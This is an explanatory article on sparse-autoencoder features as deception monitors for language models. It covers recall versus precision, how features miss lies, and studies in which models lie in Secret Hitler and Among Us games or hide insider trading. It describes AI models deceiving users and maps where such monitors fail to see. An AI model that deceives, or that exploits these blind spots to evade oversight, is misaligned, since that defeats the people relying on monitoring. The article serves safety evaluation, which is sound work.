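# Does a single sparse-autoencoder feature capture the whole of a safety-relevant concept?

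## What a sparse-autoencoder feature is and what its silence is used to show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can name. Each part, called a *feature*, is one unit of the autoencoder together with the direction it adds when it is active. In the best-known examples, one feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to bugs in computer code, and a few to text about secrecy, betrayal or lying. Safety researchers took an interest in those few because, if a feature tracks deception, they can monitor it while the model works, examine whatever activates it, and treat everything else as free of deception.

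Treating the rest as clean is much harder to justify than the other steps, because of how a sparse autoencoder learns its features.

### Activation vectors and directions

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called the *activation vector*. In large language models, it seems to be rare for each number to have a meaning of its own, such as how polite the text is. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

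They worked instead from the idea that a model represents each property as a direction, given by a fixed vector $W_i$. When several properties are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation vector would be the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

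(A warning about vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for these properties inside the model. From here on, *feature* means only a unit of a sparse autoencoder, and *concept* means the property a person wants to track, such as deception, which that person defines without reference to any feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw much the same line, between a number that a network computes and a quality that an input has or lacks. Whether a given feature matches a given concept is then an empirical question.)

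A space with $n$ dimensions has room for at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other. If concepts needed perpendicular directions, a model with 4,000 numbers per token could track at most 4,000 concepts. But if directions may be slightly off perpendicular, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with $n$. *Superposition* means storing more properties than there are dimensions, which makes some of them overlap.

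Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a toy network that had to compress five quantities into two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each quantity was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the two quantities in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Sparsity matters because overlap does harm only when two overlapping quantities are present together.

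The overlap still causes interference. When one concept is present, the activation vector also points slightly along its neighbours' directions, so those concepts look faintly present too. This interference has to be filtered out. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a nonlinear decoder in the toy models suppresses small interference but also shrinks the genuine values.

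It is not settled how far any of this carries over to real language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which interpretable properties sometimes have a more complicated geometry than a single line. If deception is one of these properties, no single direction could represent it fully, however good the autoencoder.

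### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If only a few concepts are present on any one token, there is some hope of recovering their directions from a large pile of activation vectors. One looks for a big set of directions such that a few of them at a time, added together, rebuild each vector. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used at Anthropic, the encoder first computes the activity of each feature $i$ from the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$:

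$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The dot product measures how well $\mathbf{x}$ matches a learned template $\mathbf{e}_i$, the number $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative result into exactly zero. That zero is what "silent" means. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from whichever features are active:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

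Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds, $F$ is the number of features, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned vector that stays the same for every token. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average over tokens of } \Big[\,|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + f_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)\Big]$$

Vertical bars stand for the length of a vector, so the first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the features' activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise bring it close to zero by making the activities tiny and the decoder vectors long. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and instead keeps the $K$ highest-scoring features on each token,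 setting the others to zero.

The two main choices in training an autoencoder are its width and its L0. *Width*, or dictionary size, is the total number of features, $F$. *L0* is the average number of features active on a token. A larger $\lambda$ or a smaller $K$ lowers L0 but usually makes the reconstruction less accurate. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors.

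Silence is the normal state of a feature, and the researchers treat it as such. With 300 features active out of a million, an average feature is silent on more than 99.97% of tokens. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

The training loss favours good reconstruction from few active features and contains nothing about concepts. A person later labels a feature "deception" after looking at the text on which it was active. If that feature is silent on a third of all deceptive text and other features reconstruct the activations there, the loss does not penalise the silence and may even be lower because of it. An encoder offset negative enough to screen out interference from neighbouring directions will also screen out faint but genuine instances of the concept.

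In a TopK autoencoder, a feature can also be silent because other features outrank it on that token, even though the activation vector still contains evidence for it (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*).

### Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024

Much of the hope for deception monitors goes back to one Anthropic study. Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. Among millions of features, they found some that looked relevant to safety, including features for secrecy, influence and manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength.

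The features also affected what the model wrote. *Steering* means holding a feature's activity at a chosen value while the model runs. When the team held the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed value, the model wrote out a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. In another test, the team asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although its architecture does not allow this. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. Increasing that feature's activity made the model reveal the word and admit that it could not forget. Few people choosing a feature to detect deception from a list of labels would have picked that one.

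Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the mere existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model trained on many stories of betrayal will have some internal representation of betrayal. The strongest examples for the "biding time" feature are lines about revenge and humiliation that read like film dialogue, and several of those for "treacherous turns" describe companies that win users over and then introduce advertisements. The team did not train the autoencoders on any text in the deployed model's human-and-assistant format. They wrote that their work had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful.

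The team could test *specificity*, which is whether the concept is really there when a feature is active. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 activations for each of four showcase features, and nearly all the strong activations fitted the label. They acknowledged more trouble measuring *sensitivity*, which is how reliably a feature becomes active when its concept is there. It is hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way, and a feature may stand for something narrower than its label, a problem that gets worse as concepts get more abstract. In one basic check, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded strongly to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but no Wikipedia sentence would serve in the same way for deception.

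### The argument from silence

Written out, the reasoning that turns a quiet feature into reassurance has three steps.

1. The tracked feature stayed below its threshold on these inputs.
2. The feature rises above its threshold whenever the concept is present.
3. So the concept was absent from these inputs.

The logic is fine. The first step is a measurement that anyone with access to the model and the autoencoder can repeat. Everything else rests on the second, and the second is a claim about *recall*: the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature is active. Read literally, it puts recall at 100%. *Precision* runs the other way; it is the share of the feature's activations on which the concept is present. The two can come apart completely. A feature that is active on one deceptive transcript in ten thousand, and on nothing else, has perfect precision and next to no recall.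 (Specificity and sensitivity, as interpretability researchers use the words, are precision and recall.)

The need for the second step is explicit in an Anthropic post that sketches hypothetical safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy, for models much more capable than those of the time. In one sketch, the developers identify features related to deception and harmful plans, monitor them during use, and end the session if one of high concern becomes active. The sketch supports this approach with a hypothetical test on three *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to misbehave. In every instance of misbehaviour, some of the features of concern were active. This imagined result concerns recall for a set of features, any of which may catch a given case, so it is much easier to achieve than the same recall with a single feature. The post's author did not think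 that any of the sketches fully succeeded.

Practice may have moved in this direction. A set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4b*, describes an automated pipeline that picked out features for deception, reward hacking and similar concepts and sampled transcripts from the model's training. Features need only decent precision to find transcripts worth reading, but any conclusion about the transcripts that no feature flagged depends on their recall.

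The evidence that usually accompanies a feature does not show its recall, the share of texts containing the concept on which the feature is active. Most feature labels come from *top-activating examples*, the texts on which the feature was most active. For example, someone reads twenty of them, sees that all twenty involve deceit, and labels the feature "deception". But the list includes only texts on which the feature was active, so however long it is, it omits any deceptive text on which the feature was silent. Raising the activation threshold to remove weak, off-topic activations improves precision, but it cannot raise recall and may lower it.

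Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's own activating examples, then counted how often the feature responded. Among 1,347 features that scored very well on interpretability, 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples, so poor imitation does not explain the failures. Most features did well, but this is an easy test because it holds each feature to the standard of its own examples rather than to a concept that a person defined beforehand.

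Two months after the Claude 3 Sonnet study, Anthropic ran a tougher test of its four showcase features. For the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson had a model rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to the four concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly did not activate on snippets rated highly relevant. One passage about the growth of axons in the central nervous system scored ten out of ten for neuroscience, but the brain-science feature did not activate on any of its tokens. The team asked readers to treat the results like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and the ratings came from a language model with human spot checks, but the same group had chosen these features for being easy to interpret.

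Rarity probably makes a deception feature more likely to miss paraphrases. In one of the TopK autoencoders that Huang and colleagues trained on GPT-2, a small older model, common features stayed active on 99.8% of paraphrases of a text that had activated them, compared with 65% for rare features.

Steering replaces $f_i$ with a chosen number and adds that much of the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. This bypasses the encoder, whose template $\mathbf{e}_i$ and offset determine when the feature is silent. A successful test shows that pushing the model along this direction is enough to produce the behaviour. The model may have other routes to the same behaviour that leave the feature at zero, so the test does not show that the feature "is" the concept, although steering has convinced people of this.

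Turning a feature down is more informative than turning it up. If the model still deceives when the feature is held at zero, something else is producing the deception. But this experiment requires a set of known deceptive cases, and anyone who has one can measure the feature's recall directly.

Noise can lower a feature's recall, and so can the way the autoencoder represents the concept. The autoencoder may have split the concept over several features (*feature splitting*), or a narrower feature may fire instead on some of the cases (*feature absorption*). The relevant part of the activation vector may also be missing from the autoencoder's reconstruction (*reconstruction error*).

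### What 70% recall leaves behind

In a hypothetical case, a developer has 10,000 transcripts of a model at work. The model deceives its user in 100 of them, but the developer does not know which. The tracked feature counts as active on a transcript if its activation exceeds its threshold on any token. It has 70% recall and no false alarms.

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
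| Deceptive | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Honest | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

Before looking at the feature, the chance that a transcript picked at random is deceptive is 1%. Given silence, it is 30 out of 9,930, or about 0.3%. In general, if the concept is present in a share $p$ of inputs, recall is $r$, and the feature is wrongly active on a share $a$ of the inputs without the concept, then

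$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

When the concept is rare and false alarms are few, this comes to roughly $p(1-r)$, the starting chance multiplied by the miss rate, which is 0.3 here. The feature's silence is therefore some evidence that the concept is absent, but the developer would need a recall of about 99% to cut the chance a hundredfold.

The 0.3% figure is low mostly because 99% of the transcripts were honest to begin with. A feature that was never active would still leave a figure of 1%. This feature misses 30 deceptive transcripts. The developer who reads the 70 flagged ones finds deception in all of them and has good reason to be impressed, but learns nothing about the other 30.

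Silence over a whole collection is stronger evidence than silence on a single transcript, up to a point. Suppose the feature had been silent on all 10,000 transcripts. If it misses each deceptive transcript independently with probability 0.3, it would miss three out of three about 2.7% of the time, and ten out of ten about six times in a million. Total silence would then be good evidence that deception was at most very rare. But this calculation assumes that the misses are independent, and the structural failures above give reason to doubt that. If the feature responds to false statements but never to misleading omissions, it would be just as silent over a thousand omissions as over one. The developer therefore needs to know which deceptive transcripts the feature misses as well as how many, and can learn that only from deceptive transcripts that somebody collected without using the feature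 to find them.

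## Define the concept, choose a feature and measure how often it misses

A developer has to define deception before collecting deceptive transcripts to test a feature on. The next steps are to choose a feature, set a rule for when it counts as active, and measure how many of the transcripts it misses. Each of these decisions can change the recall figure, so the developer should make them in that order and write each one down before looking at the result.

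### What counts as deception

Four kinds cover most of what a safety argument is likely to worry about.

- *Fabrication*: the model states something that it has reason to think false, such as that the software tests passed when they failed.
- *Omission*: everything the model states is true, but it leaves out a fact that the listener needs, such as the three tests it skipped.
- *Concealment*: the model hides something about itself, perhaps its instructions or an action it took, often by deflecting a direct question.
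- *Strategic lying*: the model states a falsehood because of what the listener will then believe and do.

The kinds overlap because strategic lying is defined by the reason for a statement and the others by its form. A model that falsely claims the tests passed so that its user will release the code is both fabricating and lying strategically, so its transcript should have both labels.

Strategic lying matters most for safety and is the hardest to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to test a detector for it. One difficulty is telling strategic deception from a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play may be fooling its owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users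 named Alice may be deceiving them, or may have learned to respond that way to the name. Smith et al. suggest changing what the listener seems to know and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

Role-play is another difficulty. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that all was well and, between lines of dialogue, described its own stiff posture and steady gaze. Under MASK's rules, this is a lie. Smith and colleagues suspect the model was writing fiction, in which case there may have been no intent to deceive for a detector to find.

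A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the same team told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of that identity. They think the prompt probably changed the model's beliefs about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake.

A common way to avoid these problems is to target *known falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. These are easier to produce, but Smith and colleagues point out that the questions about reflex, role-play and belief all still arise in a slightly different form. They suggest that a detector of known falsehoods would catch strategic deception too. That seems right for lies but not for omissions, which can mislead without containing a false statement.

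Another way is to read the model's written reasoning and label a transcript deceptive if the model spells out a plan to deceive. Such labels are rarely in doubt, but a transcript is labelled honest whenever the model deceives without stating a plan. If the tracked feature responded only to written talk of deceiving people, it would have perfect recall on a test set labelled this way, and the result would not show that it misses the unstated cases.

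Measurement is still useful, but a recall figure holds only for the written definition of the concept used to measure it. Doubtful cases such as role-play should form a separate group.

### Positives and close negatives

A test set needs deceptive examples (positives) and honest ones (negatives), and the honest ones should resemble the deceptive ones as closely as possible. If all the lies come from spy stories and all the honest text comes from recipe sites, a feature for spies will appear to detect deception very well.

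*Telling FIBS* (2026) takes its examples from games of *Among Us*, in which language models play either Crewmates or hidden Impostors and argue about who is who. Each example is one statement to the other players. The dataset provides close negatives by including both true and false statements from each role.

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor | Deceptive role, no lie | Ordinary lie |
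| Crewmate | Ordinary honest statement | Honest role, false statement |

A feature active across the top row tracks the role, and one active down the right-hand column tracks falsehood. Testing only ordinary lies and ordinary honest statements would not distinguish the two.

A judge model that was given what the player actually knew labeled each statement twice, and the dataset keeps only statements whose two labels agree. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers generated all 1,616 false Crewmate statements by replaying the situation with an added instruction to assert a particular falsehood. They also removed statements that misled without asserting anything false. This makes the labels cleaner but excludes most of what a person would call omission, so recall measured on this set would not cover it.

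A feature may also respond to vocabulary rather than to the concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on reasoning text than on other text. The team inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became active. A deception feature chosen in the same way could easily be a feature for the word "lie". The negatives should therefore include honest text with many deception-related words, such as a news report of a fraud trial or a model's truthful explanation of how phishing works.

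The developer then divides the examples into three parts, one for choosing the feature, one for setting its threshold and one for measuring recall. All versions of a scenario should go in the same part. If thirty rewordings of the same insider-trading story are spread across the parts, the final test mostly measures whether the feature activates on that story again.

### Searching by label: the Secret Agenda study

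The obvious way to find a candidate feature is to search for "deception" in the short feature labels that come with public collections of sparse autoencoders. Another language model wrote each label after reading texts that activate the feature.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested features they had found this way. They needed unambiguous lies, so they adapted *Secret Hitler*, a party game in which a hidden minority tries to get its leader elected. Each model received a ready-made transcript of the first five rounds and joined in the sixth as the secret Fascist Leader, who was running for president. The other players demanded to know its party. A rule forbade lying, but nobody enforced it. The model could tell the truth and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win.

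All 38 models lied at least once. Some of the largest lied in every trial, while Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. In a version with snails and slugs instead of political parties, all six models the team tried also lied at least once.

The study of features covered far fewer models. For Google's Gemma 2, the team took a dictionary of about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, and searched the feature labels for words such as "dishonesty" and "manipulation". They then looked at which of the features became active when the model lied.

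| Feature | Automatic label | In most of the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | Dormant |
| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | Dormant |
| 6442 | deception and manipulation | Dormant |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | Dormant |
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | Active |

The four dormant features also stayed quiet on selected examples of a simulated stock trader hiding its insider trading from its manager.

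This result counts against treating an inactive feature 14971 as reassurance, but it is small and preliminary. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the team lost some records when a hosting service closed. They report feature activity as "most" and "reliably" rather than as counts, so readers cannot calculate recall. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so the doubt about role-play applies here too. It also described secret loyalties and hidden roles at length. Feature 5665 may have been responding to that description, and might have been just as active if the model had told the truth.

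Suppose, though, that the dormant features really were silent through dozens of plain lies. There would still be at least two explanations. The label may be wrong: a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" may really respond to stories *about* betrayal, and it was then right to stay silent, because nobody in the game was telling such a story. Or the label may be roughly right and the feature incomplete, so that it responds to many deceptions but misses this sort. Both produce the same zero on the same lie, and DeLeeuw and colleagues leave both open. (For feature 10248, the silence hardly needs explaining. A player lying about his party is not spreading misinformation in the news.)

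A feature may miss cases because its label is wrong or because it captures only part of the concept. The reason does not matter for the inactivity claim, but it affects what to do next. The feature should be replaced if its label is wrong, but if it is incomplete, combining it with other features may be enough.

The team's steering experiments do not settle the question either. The team used another company's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B to adjust more than 100 hand-picked features, many with labels about deception. The model still lied about its side even with such features set to their minimum, though turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but also wrecked the model's prose.

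*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which introduced the game setting that *Telling FIBS* later used, by contrast found two sparse-autoencoder features that detected deception well, although neither could steer the model towards lying less. The Secret Agenda study shows that a search for labels can return a handful of features that mostly fail to track lies, but it does not establish that no single feature can track them in a game of this kind.

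### Testing a feature against its own examples

One way to tell a bad label from an unreliable feature is to test the feature without using the label. Tian and colleagues did this in their sensitivity test and found that some highly interpretable features missed most new texts resembling the features' own examples. The test has four steps.

1. Run the model and its autoencoder over 2 million tokens of ordinary text and collect 15 snippets that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations. Each snippet keeps about ten tokens on either side of the active one.
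2. Show the snippets to a language model, with the active tokens marked, and ask for new texts that share whatever the snippets have in common. The prompt contains no description of the feature. When the researchers tried adding an automatic description, the new texts activated the feature *less* often, apparently because the descriptions were too general.
3. Run ten of the new texts through the original model and check whether the feature becomes active on each.
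4. Divide the number of successes by ten. The result is the feature's *sensitivity*.

If a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" scores 0.95 here but does not activate on the Secret Agenda lies, it responds reliably to something that excludes those lies, and its label is too broad. If it scores 0.3, it often misses even the sort of text its label was based on, and a better label would not fix that. The distinction between a bad label and an incomplete feature is not entirely sharp, because a feature that perfectly covers betrayal in fiction is both a narrow feature with an exact label and an incomplete feature for deception. Which description is more useful depends on how the developer defines the concept.

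The human judges did not know where any text came from when they found the failed texts almost as convincing as genuine examples. They rated 102 texts, each beside several genuine examples for a feature, and called only one of the 62 failures "unrelated". As a control, the researchers included 16 texts written for a different feature, and the judges rated all of them unrelated or weakly related.

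A small share of the failures may still come from the test itself. Eight of the highly interpretable features did not activate on any of their new texts. For three of them, this may be because the texts began with the words that should have activated the feature, with no context before them.

The choice of features to test also matters a good deal. Tian and colleagues dropped any feature that had fewer than 15 activating snippets in 2 million tokens, or that failed to respond to at least 90% of its own snippets after they were shortened. These two filters left 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled from a dictionary of about a million. The filters make sense, since without them a low score might only mean that the snippets were too short. But a feature for strategic lying is likely to be rare and to depend on long context (who knows what, and who asked), so it is the kind of feature that the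 filters would remove.

In the test, sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider. For a middle layer of a small Gemma 2 model, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. The average share of misses roughly doubled, from about 7% to about 14%. Sensitivity still fell after the researchers adjusted for how often the features were active, and it fell in all seven types of autoencoder they tried, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. At a given width, autoencoders with more features active per token had somewhat higher sensitivity.

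These averages cover only the features that passed the filters, and fewer passed in wider dictionaries. The filter on shortened snippets alone removed 51% of features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. Nobody knows how the removed features would have scored. Still, a developer who moves to a wider dictionary because its deception features have more specific labels should expect some loss of reliability and run the test again.

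### Letting the labelled examples choose

The positives and negatives can also pick the candidate directly, and there are two usual ways of doing it.

One goes through a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activation vectors. The probe learns a direction $\mathbf{w}$ along which deceptive and honest examples differ. The simplest version subtracts the average honest vector from the average deceptive one. The developer then looks for the feature whose decoder direction comes closest to it:

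$$\text{similarity}_i = \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i}{|\mathbf{w}|\,|\mathbf{d}_i|}$$

A value of 1 means that the two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. This is quick to compute, but it compares $\mathbf{w}$ only with what the feature *adds* when it is active. Whether the feature activates depends on the encoder template $\mathbf{e}_i$ and the offset $b_i$, so a feature can point in the same direction as $\mathbf{w}$ and still almost never activate. A feature with high similarity is therefore worth testing, but the similarity doesn't measure how often the feature misses the concept.

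The other way is a *one-feature sparse probe*. For each feature in turn, the developer finds the cut-off on its activity that best separates the positives from the negatives, and then keeps the feature with the best result. (Allowing the probe several features is a way to test whether the concept is split between them.) A common score is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

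*SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores features in much this way on artificial data with 16,384 built-in properties, so the researchers know exactly when each is present. It counts a feature as active whenever its activity is above zero. F1 is not ideal for ranking candidates for an inactivity claim, because a feature can have a fairly high F1 with excellent precision but mediocre recall. For example, F1 is 0.82 when $P = 1$ and $R = 0.7$. It would be better to fix a tolerable false-alarm rate and choose the feature with the highest recall at that rate.

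Some researchers take a shortcut by choosing the features whose average activity differs most between the two groups. DeLeeuw and colleagues did this in a second experiment with 149 insider-trading prompts. The most discriminating features in one dictionary had labels such as "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". They separated responses that made the trade from responses that refused, because responses that make a trade contain language about trading. These features would be useless for monitoring deception outside financial trading, and perhaps within it too, since honest brokers also trade.

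The shortcut can also select a feature that is active when the concept is absent. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), the two features with the largest difference at one layer were active almost only when the instructions called for truthful answers. At a later layer, the corresponding features were active under deceptive instructions. Both kinds distinguish the two conditions well, but someone who tracked one of the truthful features and took its inactivity to mean there was no deception would have the result backwards.

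All of these searches go through thousands or millions of features, so some will match the labels by luck. If a feature were pure noise, active on any given example with probability one half, the chance that it would be active on all of 10 deceptive examples and silent on all of 10 honest ones would be $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. A dictionary of a million such features would therefore contain, on average, about one perfect "deception feature". Real features are active far less often and are not independent of one another, but they can still match by luck. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which worked with image models, matched human-labelled concepts to the features of an *untrained* autoencoder and found that the matching scores went up as the dictionary got larger. A feature that matched by luck will do poorly on new examples,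 so recall has to be measured on data that played no part in choosing the feature.

### The threshold and the rule for combining tokens

A feature has an activation value for every token, but a deception label usually applies to a whole response, so the evaluator has to combine several hundred values into one judgment.

Taking the feature's maximum activity over a response suits a monitor because a lie may occupy only a few words, but it also produces more false alarms. If the feature is wrongly above its threshold on one token in a thousand, independently for each token, it will flag about 26% of honest responses that are 300 tokens long. Averaging over the response reduces the effect of these stray activations but can also hide a short lie. For example, an activity of 6 on one token and 0 on the other 299 averages to 0.02. Requiring activity above the threshold on several tokens is a compromise,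 but it helps only if the feature tends to stay active for the length of a lie.

The order of the operations matters as well. To save computing time, one can average the activation vectors first and put the result through the encoder once. Suppose the encoder's score for a feature, before ReLU sets negative values to zero, is 2 on one token and −1 on each of the next three. The feature is active on the first token. The averaged vector has a score of −0.25, so the feature is silent. With a ReLU encoder, this can only go one way:

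$$\text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}} + b_i\big)\;\le\;\text{average over tokens of }\,\text{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i\big)$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the averaged activation vector. Averaging first can therefore create misses that have nothing to do with the feature.

The choice of tokens also matters. The Secret Agenda prompt describes hidden loyalties, unenforced rules and the chance to mislead, so a feature that responds to this content may be active before the model writes anything. If the concept is deception *by the model*, the feature should be judged on its activity over the tokens that the model produced.

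With the rule in place, the developer can choose the threshold using honest examples alone. Given 1,000 close negatives and a tolerable false-alarm rate of 1%, the developer sets the threshold so that only the ten highest-scoring negatives exceed it, then keeps it fixed. Recall at a threshold of zero is also worth measuring, because no threshold can recover a positive on which the feature is exactly zero throughout. If recall at zero is 70%, this feature will miss the other 30% however many false alarms the developer accepts.

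### Recall for each kind of lie

Each kind of deception needs its own recall figure, because overall recall mostly reflects the kind that was easiest to collect. A feature that catches 190 of 200 fabrications but only 2 of 20 omissions has an overall recall of 87%, even though it misses 90% of the omissions.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) show how much kinds of deception can differ. They trained probes on Gemma-2-27B, using either its ordinary (dense) activation vectors or the activations of the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder at the same layer. The training lies mixed fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The tests used four other kinds of deception from an existing benchmark.

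In the Convincing Game, the model follows an instruction to persuade the user of something untrue about itself, such as that it is human. In Gender Secret, a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender and denies it, which is a fairly pure case of concealment. The two harm-pressure sets involve dangerous topics. In one, the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question it could have answered correctly. In the other, it falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

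The table shows results for the simplest probe, a logistic regression. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Test set | Recall, dense | Recall, SAE | AUROC, dense | AUROC, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gender Secret | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Harm pressure, wrong choice | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
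| Harm pressure, denied knowledge | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Across the seven types of probe that Moustafa and colleagues tried, the two representations performed about equally well, with the sparse features slightly worse more often than better. The researchers had expected the sparse features to isolate the deception signal more cleanly. Performance varied much more between kinds of lie. One sparse probe caught 86% of the lies in the Convincing Game but 11% of those in Gender Secret.

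Even the recall of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because we can learn very little from recall without a false-alarm rate. The probe's AUROC is only 0.67, which implies that it also flags at least about 28% of the honest responses. The area under the curve is at least the recall times the share of honest responses that the probe leaves unflagged, so that share can be at most 0.67/0.93, or about 72%. The team used a default threshold of 0.5 and left the control of false alarms to later work.

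An AUROC of 0.31 means that the probe usually ranks honest responses as *more* deceptive than the lies. The effect was stronger on a different model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. A dense probe there caught 99% of the lies in the Convincing Game but essentially none of the denials of hazardous knowledge, where its AUROC was 0.13. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a plain fabrication and a denial made under safety pressure in opposite ways. They acknowledge, though, that the artificial training lies were very different from the test prompts, which may explain much of the effect.

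Some of the information was present in the model's activations. The team trained a new probe on half of each test set, using activations on a follow-up question about whether the model had just been deceptive. The sparse version reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the Convincing Game and 0.76 to 0.78 on Gender Secret and the denials of knowledge, but only 0.61 on the wrong multiple-choice answers. Much of the failure therefore came from what the original probes had learned to detect. The choice of training lies also changed the results. No single kind of lie was the best to train on across all the test sets, and the full mixture was never the best for any of them. A developer who picks a feature using fabrications has no strong reason to expect the same feature to do best on omissions.

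These results are limited evidence about a single tracked feature, because every sparse probe in the study could use all 131,072 features at once. One well-chosen feature might work better on unfamiliar lies than a probe overfitted to its training data, but the study did not test that. The study sorted only its training lies into fabrication, omission and exaggeration, so it does not report recall for each type. It also ran no significance tests, so the small gaps between dense and sparse results deserve little weight.

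### What no misses in 300 allows

Suppose the developer tests the feature on 300 positives that were not used to choose it or set its threshold, and it is active on every one. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could still be higher.

If the feature misses a share $m$ of such inputs, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent examples is $(1-m)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $m$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

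$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n = 300$, this gives 1%. A feature that misses one deception in a hundred would still miss none in such a test about one time in twenty.

| Positives tested, no misses | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

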